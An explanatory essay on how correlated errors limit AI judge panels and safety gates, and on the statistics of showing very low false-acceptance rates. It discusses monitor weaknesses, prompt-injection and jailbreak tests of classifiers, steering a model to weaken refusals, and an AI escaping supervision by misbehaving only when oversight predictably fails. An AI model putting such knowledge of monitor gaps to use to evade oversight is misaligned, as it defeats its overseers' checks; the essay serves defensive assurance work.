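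*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) presents a method for estimating how far reference labels share the errors of AI judges. The method assumes that a single common cause produces all the shared error, and the data cannot confirm this assumption.

### More capable models err more alike

Kim and colleagues analysed two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. After the researchers allowed for this, pairs of more accurate models still agreed on wrong answers more often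 than pairs of less accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with chance-adjusted similarity. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so they are better evidence for the trend than for how similar current models are.

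This trend reduces the benefit of upgrading a gate. Suppose two checks each err 10% of the time with *r* = 0.25, and their replacements each err 5% of the time with *r* = 0.4. The old checks err together on 3.25% of instances, and the new ones on 2.15%. The upgrade cuts shared errors by about a third, but would have cut them by three quarters if the errors were independent in both pairs.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such studies can mistake the effect of hard questions for similarity between models. When they reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that accounted for question difficulty, most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and some of it became slightly negative.

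But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, questions that all of these models got wrong looked hard, so the correlation disappeared. It returned when they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

The dispute over whether shared errors come from hard questions or from mistakes the models learned in common matters less to an operator deciding how many checks to include in a vote. If every check gets a question wrong, the vote fails either way. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy, because switching to another model won't help with a question that is hard for all of them.

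### How many votes a panel is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured *r* for pairs of checks that judged the same claims true or false. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and claims from five datasets. They calculated *r* on the false claims only, so it describes shared false acceptances.

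The study measured each model's judgment in two ways: from its output, and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect truth in the model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the outputs but no more independent of one another. At matched rates of saying "true", the correlation between models (*r*) was 0.25 for outputs and 0.28 for probes. Both outputs in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, while both probes in a pair accepted 9.1%.

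The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/*r*, so checks with these correlations would provide at most four effective votes for outputs and about 3.6 for probes, however many are run. The table compares these figures with others from 2026.

| Checks | Mean *r* | Limit on effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of 15 open-weight models on false claims | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Probes in the same models | 0.28 | 3.6 |
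| 21 combinations of judge models and prompts, labelling products for online shops | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Nine judges from seven companies, comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Six models of similar accuracy, answering exam questions | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Repeated answers from one model to such questions | 0.80 | 1.3 |

The limit of four has caveats. It is an average, and the share of false claims that both probes accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models and datasets. A different kind of probe gave a noticeably higher *r*. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, unlike most current AI agents.

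Even an accurate value of *r* would not determine how often a majority vote fails. If each check errs 10% of the time and *r* = 0.25, Cantelli's inequality caps a large panel's error rate at about 12%, so the individual error rate and *r* are not enough to rule out that the panel does worse than one check.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared a panel of nine models with its individual members. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. On 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

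*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 0.75. A vote among fifteen independent models with these accuracies would have scored about 0.98. The vote fell short of Gemini partly because it gave models that scored below 0.6 the same weight as the others, so an operator who knows which model is best may get better results by using it alone.

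Panels can help when their members are closer in quality. The 21 combinations in *SynthAVE* (2026) were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

The highest error correlation between different companies' models comes from a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The mean error correlation was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. At 0.77, the models would provide at most 1.3 effective votes.

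I don't think this figure is comparable with the others. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If two people forecast coin tosses at roughly 50%, their errors will be close to +0.5 or −0.5, depending on how the coin lands. The errors will correlate almost perfectly even if the forecasters never make the same mistake. Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", which is better evidence of a shared error.

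Multiple-choice tests can hide shared ignorance. If 50 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is 0.75⁵⁰, less than one in a million. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. For every multiple-choice question, at least one model chose the right answer, but all the models failed the same 10 questions when they had to write the answer themselves. Many gates ask for yes-or-no verdicts, so their operators should check whether the models can also explain what is wrong with a harmful proposal.

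### Random and systematic errors in people

People's errors can be random or systematic. Suppose judges rate the risk of a contract from 0 to 100. Each rating typically varies randomly by 20 points, and all the judges rate this kind of contract 10 points too low on average. Averaging 100 ratings reduces the random error to about 2 points but leaves the shared error at 10. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula, in which averaging does not reduce the shared error.

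For the same reason, the 20 million samples used to settle an objection in doubly-efficient debate don't protect against a popular misconception. If 70% of people believe something false, a larger sample only estimates that percentage more precisely.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collects studies that show both kinds of error. Among wines entered in more than three of thirteen competitions, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, but 84% of those winners got no award at another competition. Much of this variation looks random, so averaging over more competitions should reduce the error.

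In another study, 103 professional musicians tried to pick the winners of real music competitions. They were right 25.7% of the time when they heard only the sound, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 47% of the time when they watched silent video, although 82% of them had said that sound was the important cue. Adding more musicians who judged by sound would not have identified the winners more reliably. But the competition juries had seen the performers, so appearance may have biased their choice of winner. The study therefore does not show whether the musicians or the juries judged the music better.

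Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine AI judges are worth. This comparison favours people because the majority human view defines the right answer, so any mistake that most people share counts as correct.

Adding a person to an AI panel may not remove the errors that models learned from human writing. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases across five topics correlated strongly with those of the AI models (0.87). The correlation disappeared on later questions, and five topics are too few for a firm conclusion.

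### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving's 2025 proposal for systematically wrong judges, published by UK AISI, allows for human errors in unknown places:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks questions on which he thinks people's answers are unreliable.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in a stated distribution.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.

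Irving concludes that Alice then needs an argument robust to these errors, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 papers support a claim, and 66 do. If the papers are the only questions and ε is 10%, Bob can overrule nine of the supporting papers. Alice still has 57, a majority, and wins. If only 50 papers supported the claim, Bob could defeat her by overruling one.

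The difficulty is deciding which distribution ε refers to. It could be the questions people normally answer, or the questions that trained debaters end up putting to them, and these may be very different. Suppose people are reliable except on database permissions, which make up 1% of ordinary questions, and that debaters learn to steer 60% of debates there. With ε = 1%, each choice causes a problem:

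- If ε refers to ordinary questions, Bob can overrule every answer about permissions. This protects against all the human errors, but Alice can no longer win with a true claim that depends on those answers.
- If ε refers to the questions that come up in debates, Bob can overrule only 1% of them, while people may be wrong on up to 60%.

The operator can observe the questions that come up in debates but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In either case, the claim that people err on at most an ε-fraction of questions remains an assumption.

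A reader also pointed out that almost any particular claim depends on a tiny share of all possible questions. If Bob chooses his rule after seeing the claim, he may be able to overrule everything relevant to it. A broad distribution of questions therefore makes ε = 1% far stricter than it sounds.

Bob also cannot write a rule covering every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob's state at the start and asking that copy whether to mark each question, restoring the saved state each time. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it does not mark too many. For this to work, the copy might have to work through much of the debate in advance.

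Irving responds to the objection that nobody can verify ε without correct answers by proposing expert rechecks. These would catch mistakes caused by haste or inexperience but miss misconceptions that the experts share. If ordinary judges err on 3% of questions and the experts make the same mistake on two thirds of those, rechecking would reveal errors on only 1% of questions, so ε = 1% would wrongly appear to be enough.

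### Which shared causes each remedy removes

No available method makes checks fully independent, but an operator can remove particular causes of shared error.

| Remedy | Shared cause it removes | Shared causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different families | Quirks of one company's training or architecture | Common training data, hard questions, missing facts |
| Different evidence for each check | One missing or misleading source | Poor reasoning, false beliefs, sources that copy each other |
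| Mechanical checks | Misjudgment of anything a rule or proof can settle | A wrong rule, false inputs, harms the rule doesn't cover |
| Different ways of splitting up a question | Mistakes triggered by one set of subquestions | False beliefs that every version relies on |
| Abstention on disagreement | None, but it catches errors that the checks do not share | Any error on which the checks agree |

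Using different model families helps more than rerunning one model. In Liu's test, a Qwen model generated 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 competition problems. Its most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, while the candidate favoured by a panel of models from four companies was right 56.7% of the time. In votes of three, Chen found a smaller average gain, of 2.7 percentage points, from using different models of similar quality instead of repeated answers from the best one.

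The gain from replacing one of two different models with a model from another family is much less certain. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of probes from different families had an *r* of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of these shared false acceptances would have happened even with independent errors, so switching to a less correlated model helps little if that model is less accurate. Company names are also a poor guide to diversity. In each of the three most correlated pairs of judges in Kohli's panel, the two judges came from different companies.

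In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) choose models for a panel by how differently they write. They compress two models' answers to the same prompt together and treat the models as similar if one answer helps to compress the other. Across 38 models, majority votes by panels of five chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by panels whose members were similarly accurate. The method needs no labels, but this reduction is small for an operator who needs error rates hundreds of times lower.

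Giving judges **different evidence** addresses shared errors caused by missing information, which adding more models cannot. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tested AI judges on very long collections of video and examined 100 comparisons that the four strongest judges had got wrong. In about 61%, the search system never retrieved the deciding evidence, and in another 15% it found the right clip but passed on no still frames showing the deciding moment. Only about 22% came from faulty reasoning or misreading what was in the frame. More judges with the same frames would probably have repeated most of these errors.

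Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark were difficult for a similar reason. Each concerned either a document the models had not received or a court ruling more recent than their training data.

A gate could give one check the proposed command and have a second check look up the backup records. If the command's description falsely mentions a backup, the second check can detect this. An attacker who can alter both sources would defeat both checks. The findings above identify causes of error, but they do not measure how far *r* would fall if the checks used separate evidence.

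**Mechanical checks** replace a judgment with a calculation. A script can compare the tables a command would delete with a list of protected tables, or look up whether a user approved the deletion. Such a lookup might have caught some of the actions that Anthropic's classifier let through because it wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification, however persuasive or confusing the code is. These checks still miss the harm if the list omits a table that needs protection or the specification permits the harmful behavior.

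Gorbett and colleagues tested a mechanical check for contradictions. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check needs no labels. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset.

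The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Probes trained on both claims in each pair seldom gave contradictory answers, so on one dataset the check exposed only 5% of their shared errors. Training models to be consistent can therefore make this check less useful without making the models more accurate.

**Splitting a question in different ways** has the least direct evidence. One check might cover whether a deletion is safe, while another covers which tables it affects, when staff last tested the backup and who requested the change. Irving notes that a procedure robust to systematic human error would have to use different questions to avoid the ones people get wrong, but he offers this as a theoretical requirement.

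In Kohli's experiment, the panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes when he changed the wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers, and fell to 1.9 when he asked the judges to reason step by step. New subquestions change more than the wording, so they may do better, but an operator should measure *r* before counting on them. They can't help if every version relies on the same false record of a backup.

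**Abstention on disagreement** means accepting a proposal only when the checks agree, and otherwise sending it to a person. Gorbett and colleagues found that disagreement between two probes exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors on false claims but missed the other 60%.

When all nine judges in Kohli's panel agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. When any judge disagreed, the majority was wrong on 36.9%. The judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. At that rate, if the company with 100,000 consequential proposals a year sent every disagreement to people, they would have to review about 68,000 proposals, and their attention would probably decline as it did with Anthropic's testers.

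Unanimous agreement is more reliable on some tasks than on others. In Liu's study, all four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the 60 competition problems, about 3% of graduate science questions and 14.3% of questions in a broad knowledge test. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement among repeated answers from one model predicted correctness only weakly. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident when wrong.

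An operator can also have people review some of the cases on which the checks agree. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that the models had jointly accepted by how likely they were to be false. On one dataset, reviewing the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious would find 78% of the shared errors. The detector was much weaker on unfamiliar datasets, where it ranked a false claim above a true one only about 65% of the time (chance is 50%). Reviewers also need evidence that the models did not have, or they may make the same mistake.

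## Showing that the error rate meets the budget

Whichever remedies an operator chooses, it has to show that the finished gate stays within its error budget. The company in the running example needs a false acceptance rate of at most 10⁻³ if harmful proposals are accidents, and at most 10⁻⁷ if an adversary controls every proposal.

### Testing the gate directly

The simplest test is to give the gate *n* harmful proposals and count how many it accepts. If its false acceptance rate is *p* and the cases are independent, it blocks all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls below 5% once *p* is above about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the gate blocks every proposal, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

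The company therefore needs to test about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss to support a rate of 10⁻³, and about 30 million to support 10⁻⁷. For the 10⁻³ target, the company needs about 4,700 cases if the test plan allows one miss, and about 6,300 if the plan allows two.

A gate that only just meets the target, with a true error rate of 10⁻³, has a 5% chance of passing such a test by blocking all 3,000 cases. With a true error rate of 10⁻⁴, the chance is 74%. Developers who want a good chance of showing that a gate meets the budget therefore have to build one several times better than the budget requires.

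The company sees only about ten harmful proposals a year, so it would take 300 years to collect 3,000 real ones. Its staff would have to write or generate most of the cases. But 3,000 variations on 30 attacks may provide little more evidence than 30 cases, because the gate may accept every version of an attack or none.

Repetition also increases the number of debates needed for testing. If each verdict takes a vote over 663 debates, 30 million test cases take about 20 billion debates. The company could test single debates instead and calculate the effect of voting, but that calculation is correct only if errors are independent across debates.

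### Errors in the labels

Someone also has to decide which test cases are harmful. Suppose 1% of 3,000 cases labelled harmful are really harmless. A perfect gate accepts these 30 cases, so its measured false acceptance rate is 1%. Staff can correct this by rechecking the 30 apparent misses.

The opposite mistake is harder to find. Suppose labellers fail to recognise a share *m* of harmful proposals, and the gate accepts the same ones. Those cases never enter the test as harmful, so a clean result only shows that the true rate is below about

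*m* + 3/*n*.

With *m* = 0.5%, the bound is 0.6% for 3,000 cases and still 0.5% for 30 million. To support a rate of 10⁻⁷ this way, labellers would have to overlook fewer than one harmful proposal in ten million.

The company can avoid this problem by planting cases it knows are harmful because its staff designed them to be. These cases cover only the kinds of harm the staff thought of.

### How far testing can go

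In 1993, two papers showed that the strictest reliability targets in engineering were far beyond what testing could verify. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

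Testing still takes too long if programmers fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug before the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli noted one exception. If a system receives one input a day but testers can run ten a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. A gate for rare, consequential proposals is closer to this exception than to a flight computer. At one cent per test, 30 million runs of an automated gate would cost $300,000. The company's main difficulty is finding 30 million distinct, realistic and correctly labelled cases. Butler and Finelli also pointed out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

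The second paper asked how much confidence a clean record can justify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagined an observer with no prior knowledge who watches a system run for a time *t*₀ without failure. In their model, the probability that it survives a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After one year without failure, the observer should put the chance of another year without failure at 50%. The company's budget requires 99.9% confidence that the next year will pass without irreversible harm, and the observer would need 999 years without such harm to reach that confidence.

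Very reliable products exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But engineers learned this from many copies used over a long time, and testing alone could not have established it in advance. Anyone who wants to be confident sooner must start with strong beliefs about the product's reliability and have good reasons for them.

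### Adding evidence from before deployment

Bayesian inference combines such beliefs with test results. The observer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it using the results. But few engineers can justify a full prior for a new system, and the details they make up can determine the answer.

Engineers using *conservative Bayesian inference* specify only the parts of their prior that they can defend, then assume the worst about the rest. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) applies this method to self-driving vehicles. In the paper's simplest version, engineers state only the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault.

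If there is a fault, a high failure rate would probably have caused an accident already, and a very low one adds little future risk. The worst case lies in between. Let *x* be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the record so far, and suppose the next period contains *f* times as much operation as that record. The chance of at least one failure in it is then at most the largest value of

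(1 − *P*)(*x* − *x*^(1+*f*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

for any *x* between 0 and 1. With *P* = 90% and five times as much operation ahead as behind, the limit is 6%.

The table applies the formula to the company's budget of 1 in 1,000 a year, assuming the number of decisions stays constant. The first row uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

| Justified belief before operation | Harm-free years needed |
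|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 999 |
| 50% chance of no dangerous fault | About 280 |
| 90% chance | 39 |
| 99% chance | Just over 3 |
| 99.9% chance | None |

Most of the assurance comes from the prior belief, so the method helps only where that belief has a good basis. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when an obstacle approaches too quickly, has a substantial chance of having no faults, but they generally don't think so for complex systems based on machine learning. For those, they suggest claiming a high probability that the failure rate is below some very small limit. At the company, a fixed rule that blocks any deletion without a tested backup might justify a 99% prior belief in zero faults, but an AI gate that reads arbitrary commands would not.

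The same evidence covers less time when use is growing. The limit of 6% covers five times as much operation as the record so far. After one year of operation, that means five more years if the fleet stays the same size. Bishop and colleagues show that it means less than a year and a half if vehicles join at a constant rate. By the same reasoning, it means about 2.6 years if use doubles every year, however much clean operation has accumulated, and about nine months if use grows tenfold each year.

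In this version, one accident removes all confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault and the engineers have not said how bad a faulty system might be. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) handles failures by having the assessor assign probabilities to several ranges of failure rates. It compares the result with a standard prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. To be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will succeed, an assessor with the standard prior needs 4,602 demands without failure, while the conservative method requires about 39,000 to 47,000, depending on the ranges. If one demand fails, the totals rise to about 9,200 for the standard prior and 52,000 to 63,000 for the conservative method.

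These calculations assume that failures occur independently and with constant probability. AI failures tend to cluster, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives bounds that account for doubt about independence when no test fails.

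### Forecasting from cases that nearly fail

A test that records only "blocked" or "accepted" wastes information. A gate may have had a one in a million chance of accepting one blocked proposal and a one in ten chance of accepting another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

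1. Draw test queries from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
4. Extend the line. The score at a share of 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

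The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and for one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the method's extrapolation, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.6%, the worst of 100,000 about 2%, and the worst of a million about 5%.

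Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts of how many queries would cross a danger threshold were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, compared with 2,000 or more for the simpler method.

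The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend further, but going from 3,000 cases to the 30 million needed for 10⁻⁷ would mean extrapolating by a factor of 10,000.

The natural threshold for a majority-vote gate is 1/2, because voting cannot reduce the error rate below the share of harmful proposals above that threshold.

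The forecast can miss a separate group of hard cases, though. In the earlier example, a check erred 10% of the time on most instances and 90% of the time on the remaining 1 in 1,000. A sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of the hard cases, and all the estimated error probabilities would then be close to 10%.

### Sampling rare outputs more efficiently

Estimating a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have only a 5% chance of producing one. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which the model can compute directly, although many other answers would do the same harm.

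Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful answer with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample answers from the unsafe version, and a judge model marks the harmful ones. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to

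(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 50 times. Each appearance counts as 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 10⁻⁴, which matches the original model's rate.

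If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few samples with enormous weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore adjust how strongly they alter the model, mix the altered model's predictions with the original's, and switch to the original after the first part of an answer. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

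They also showed how much testing each request only once can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. The model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Another AI model reworded the question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the most dangerous version raised the chance to 19%. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the same request in other words.

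The two methods can be combined, because importance sampling estimates the probabilities used in the forecast. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, then used those estimates to predict the worst cases among the rest with good accuracy.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights and depends on a judge that can make mistakes. It can also greatly underestimate the error rate if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version does not make more common. The experiments used models that answer a single question without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to agents.

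Both methods assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. But attackers change their requests after each failure, and users find new tasks for a system as it improves. The 10⁻⁷ target exists because of adversaries, so the assumption is least safe where the company most needs the forecast. *Probabilistic Methods*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a further problem: an AI system that wants to escape supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. The institute lists estimating such low probabilities among its open research problems.

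### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can give a very low error rate only if its assumptions are true. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about estimates of extremely unlikely disasters. If *a* is the probability that the argument is sound, the total risk is

*a* × (risk if the argument is sound) + (1 − *a*) × (risk if it is not).

Suppose an argument gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake adds about 10⁻⁵ to the overall risk, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure. Improving that figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would make practically no difference.

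The same reasoning applies to amplification. With 663 debates per verdict, the calculated false acceptance rate is 10⁻⁷, assuming the debates are independent. If there is a 1% chance that their errors are perfectly correlated, in which case the rate is 2/5, the same as for a single debate, the overall rate is about 0.4%. That is four times the company's limit for accidents. To meet the limit, the company would have to be more than 99.75% sure that the debates are independent.

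Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that engineers can rarely be certain of a reliability claim and should include this doubt in their calculations. If an engineer is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹, but knows nothing about the rate if that claim is false, the most cautious assumption is that the system would then always fail. This gives an overall failure probability of about 1%.

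A 1% doubt is modest for a new mathematical argument. The main theorem on prover-estimator debate, for example, needed a correction after its first release. Machine-checked proofs reduce this kind of error, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, not to the system itself. They also noted that when someone finds an error in a proof, the true failure rate could be anywhere from very low to very high.

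Direct tests limit the second term without relying on the theory. If the gate blocks all 3,000 realistic harmful cases in a test, its error rate on such cases is probably below 10⁻³, even if the debates are not independent. If the theory has a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall error rate is then roughly 10⁻⁵. A tested backup also helps, whether or not the argument is right, because it reduces the harm from any proposal that gets through.

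A second argument for the same conclusion also helps, but less so if it shares an assumption with the first.

### A deployed safeguard

The published results for Anthropic's coding-agent classifier show how much can be established in practice. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from the published counts, assuming the cases are independent.

| Test | Dangerous cases accepted | 95% range |
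|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions beyond the user's instructions (earlier version) | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (earlier version) | 5.7% | 4.3% to 7.3% |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| 720 attempts to hijack the agent through text or web pages it reads | None | Up to 0.4% |

Real dangerous actions are the most informative cases but the hardest to collect. Anthropic could use one only if its agent had attempted it in an employee's session and someone had noticed. Harmless actions are plentiful, so the earlier version's false rejection rate is known much more precisely. It was 0.4% of 10,000 calls, with a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

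The result of zero in 720 is weaker evidence than it looks. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If each scenario tends to work every time or never, the test amounts to 72 independent cases, and the upper bound on the success rate is about 4%. Anthropic also reports that only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded when its newest models ran without the classifier. At that rate, fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts, so the zero is mainly evidence about the models rather than the classifier. The evaluators had also optimised the attacks against an older model, whereas a real attacker could optimise them against the current one.

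Anthropic tested its improvements more carefully. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Across the unseen attacks and those shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

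None of the measured rates is close to 10⁻³. If the company used a gate that missed 11% of its ten harmful proposals a year, and one accepted proposal in ten did irreversible harm, it would have about a 10% chance of such harm each year, 100 times its budget. To stay within the budget with this gate, it would need backups and other protections that kept irreversible harm to fewer than one in 1,000 accepted harmful proposals.

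Anthropic makes a different claim, that the classifier is safer than typical manual approval, and this is much easier to support. In the study with planted commands, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the human tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier was almost certainly better than the testers on those commands.

The evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

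*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a false rejection rate for another safeguard, a set of classifiers that stop people from extracting dangerous information from a model. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. The paper describes resistance to attack in a different form, reporting that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. An earlier version had also seemed strong, but participants in a public challenge found one method that worked across many questions, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

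Littlewood and Strigini's formula can turn hours of failed attacks into a rough estimate of a system's chance of surviving further attack, though not into a false acceptance rate. For an observer with no other knowledge, 1,700 hours without a successful attack imply about a 15% chance of surviving another 10,000 hours of equally skilled attack. Anthropic's engineers know far more about their system than that observer, but the system may also face more than 10,000 hours of attack.

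### Checking during operation

Tests before deployment cannot show that the gate still works a year later. Having people review a random sample of the proposals it accepted also reveals little when harm is rare. Only 1 in 10,000 of the company's consequential proposals is harmful before the gate filters them. If the gate broke and accepted everything, a random audit of 3,000 proposals would have a 74% chance of finding no harmful ones.

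Random audits are more useful when they sample borderline proposals more heavily. Reviewers could examine the 1% of accepted proposals that came closest to rejection, plus a random 1% of the rest. Each harmful proposal found in the random sample then counts as 100 in the estimate, as in importance sampling. This takes about 2,000 reviews a year, half of them on the proposals where errors are most likely.

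**Planted tests** measure the false acceptance rate directly. If the company sends ten known harmful proposals a day through the live gate, it collects 3,000 results in 300 days. Other software has to stop these proposals from taking effect, whatever the gate's verdict. The proposals also have to be varied and realistic, or the gate may catch them and still miss real harmful ones.

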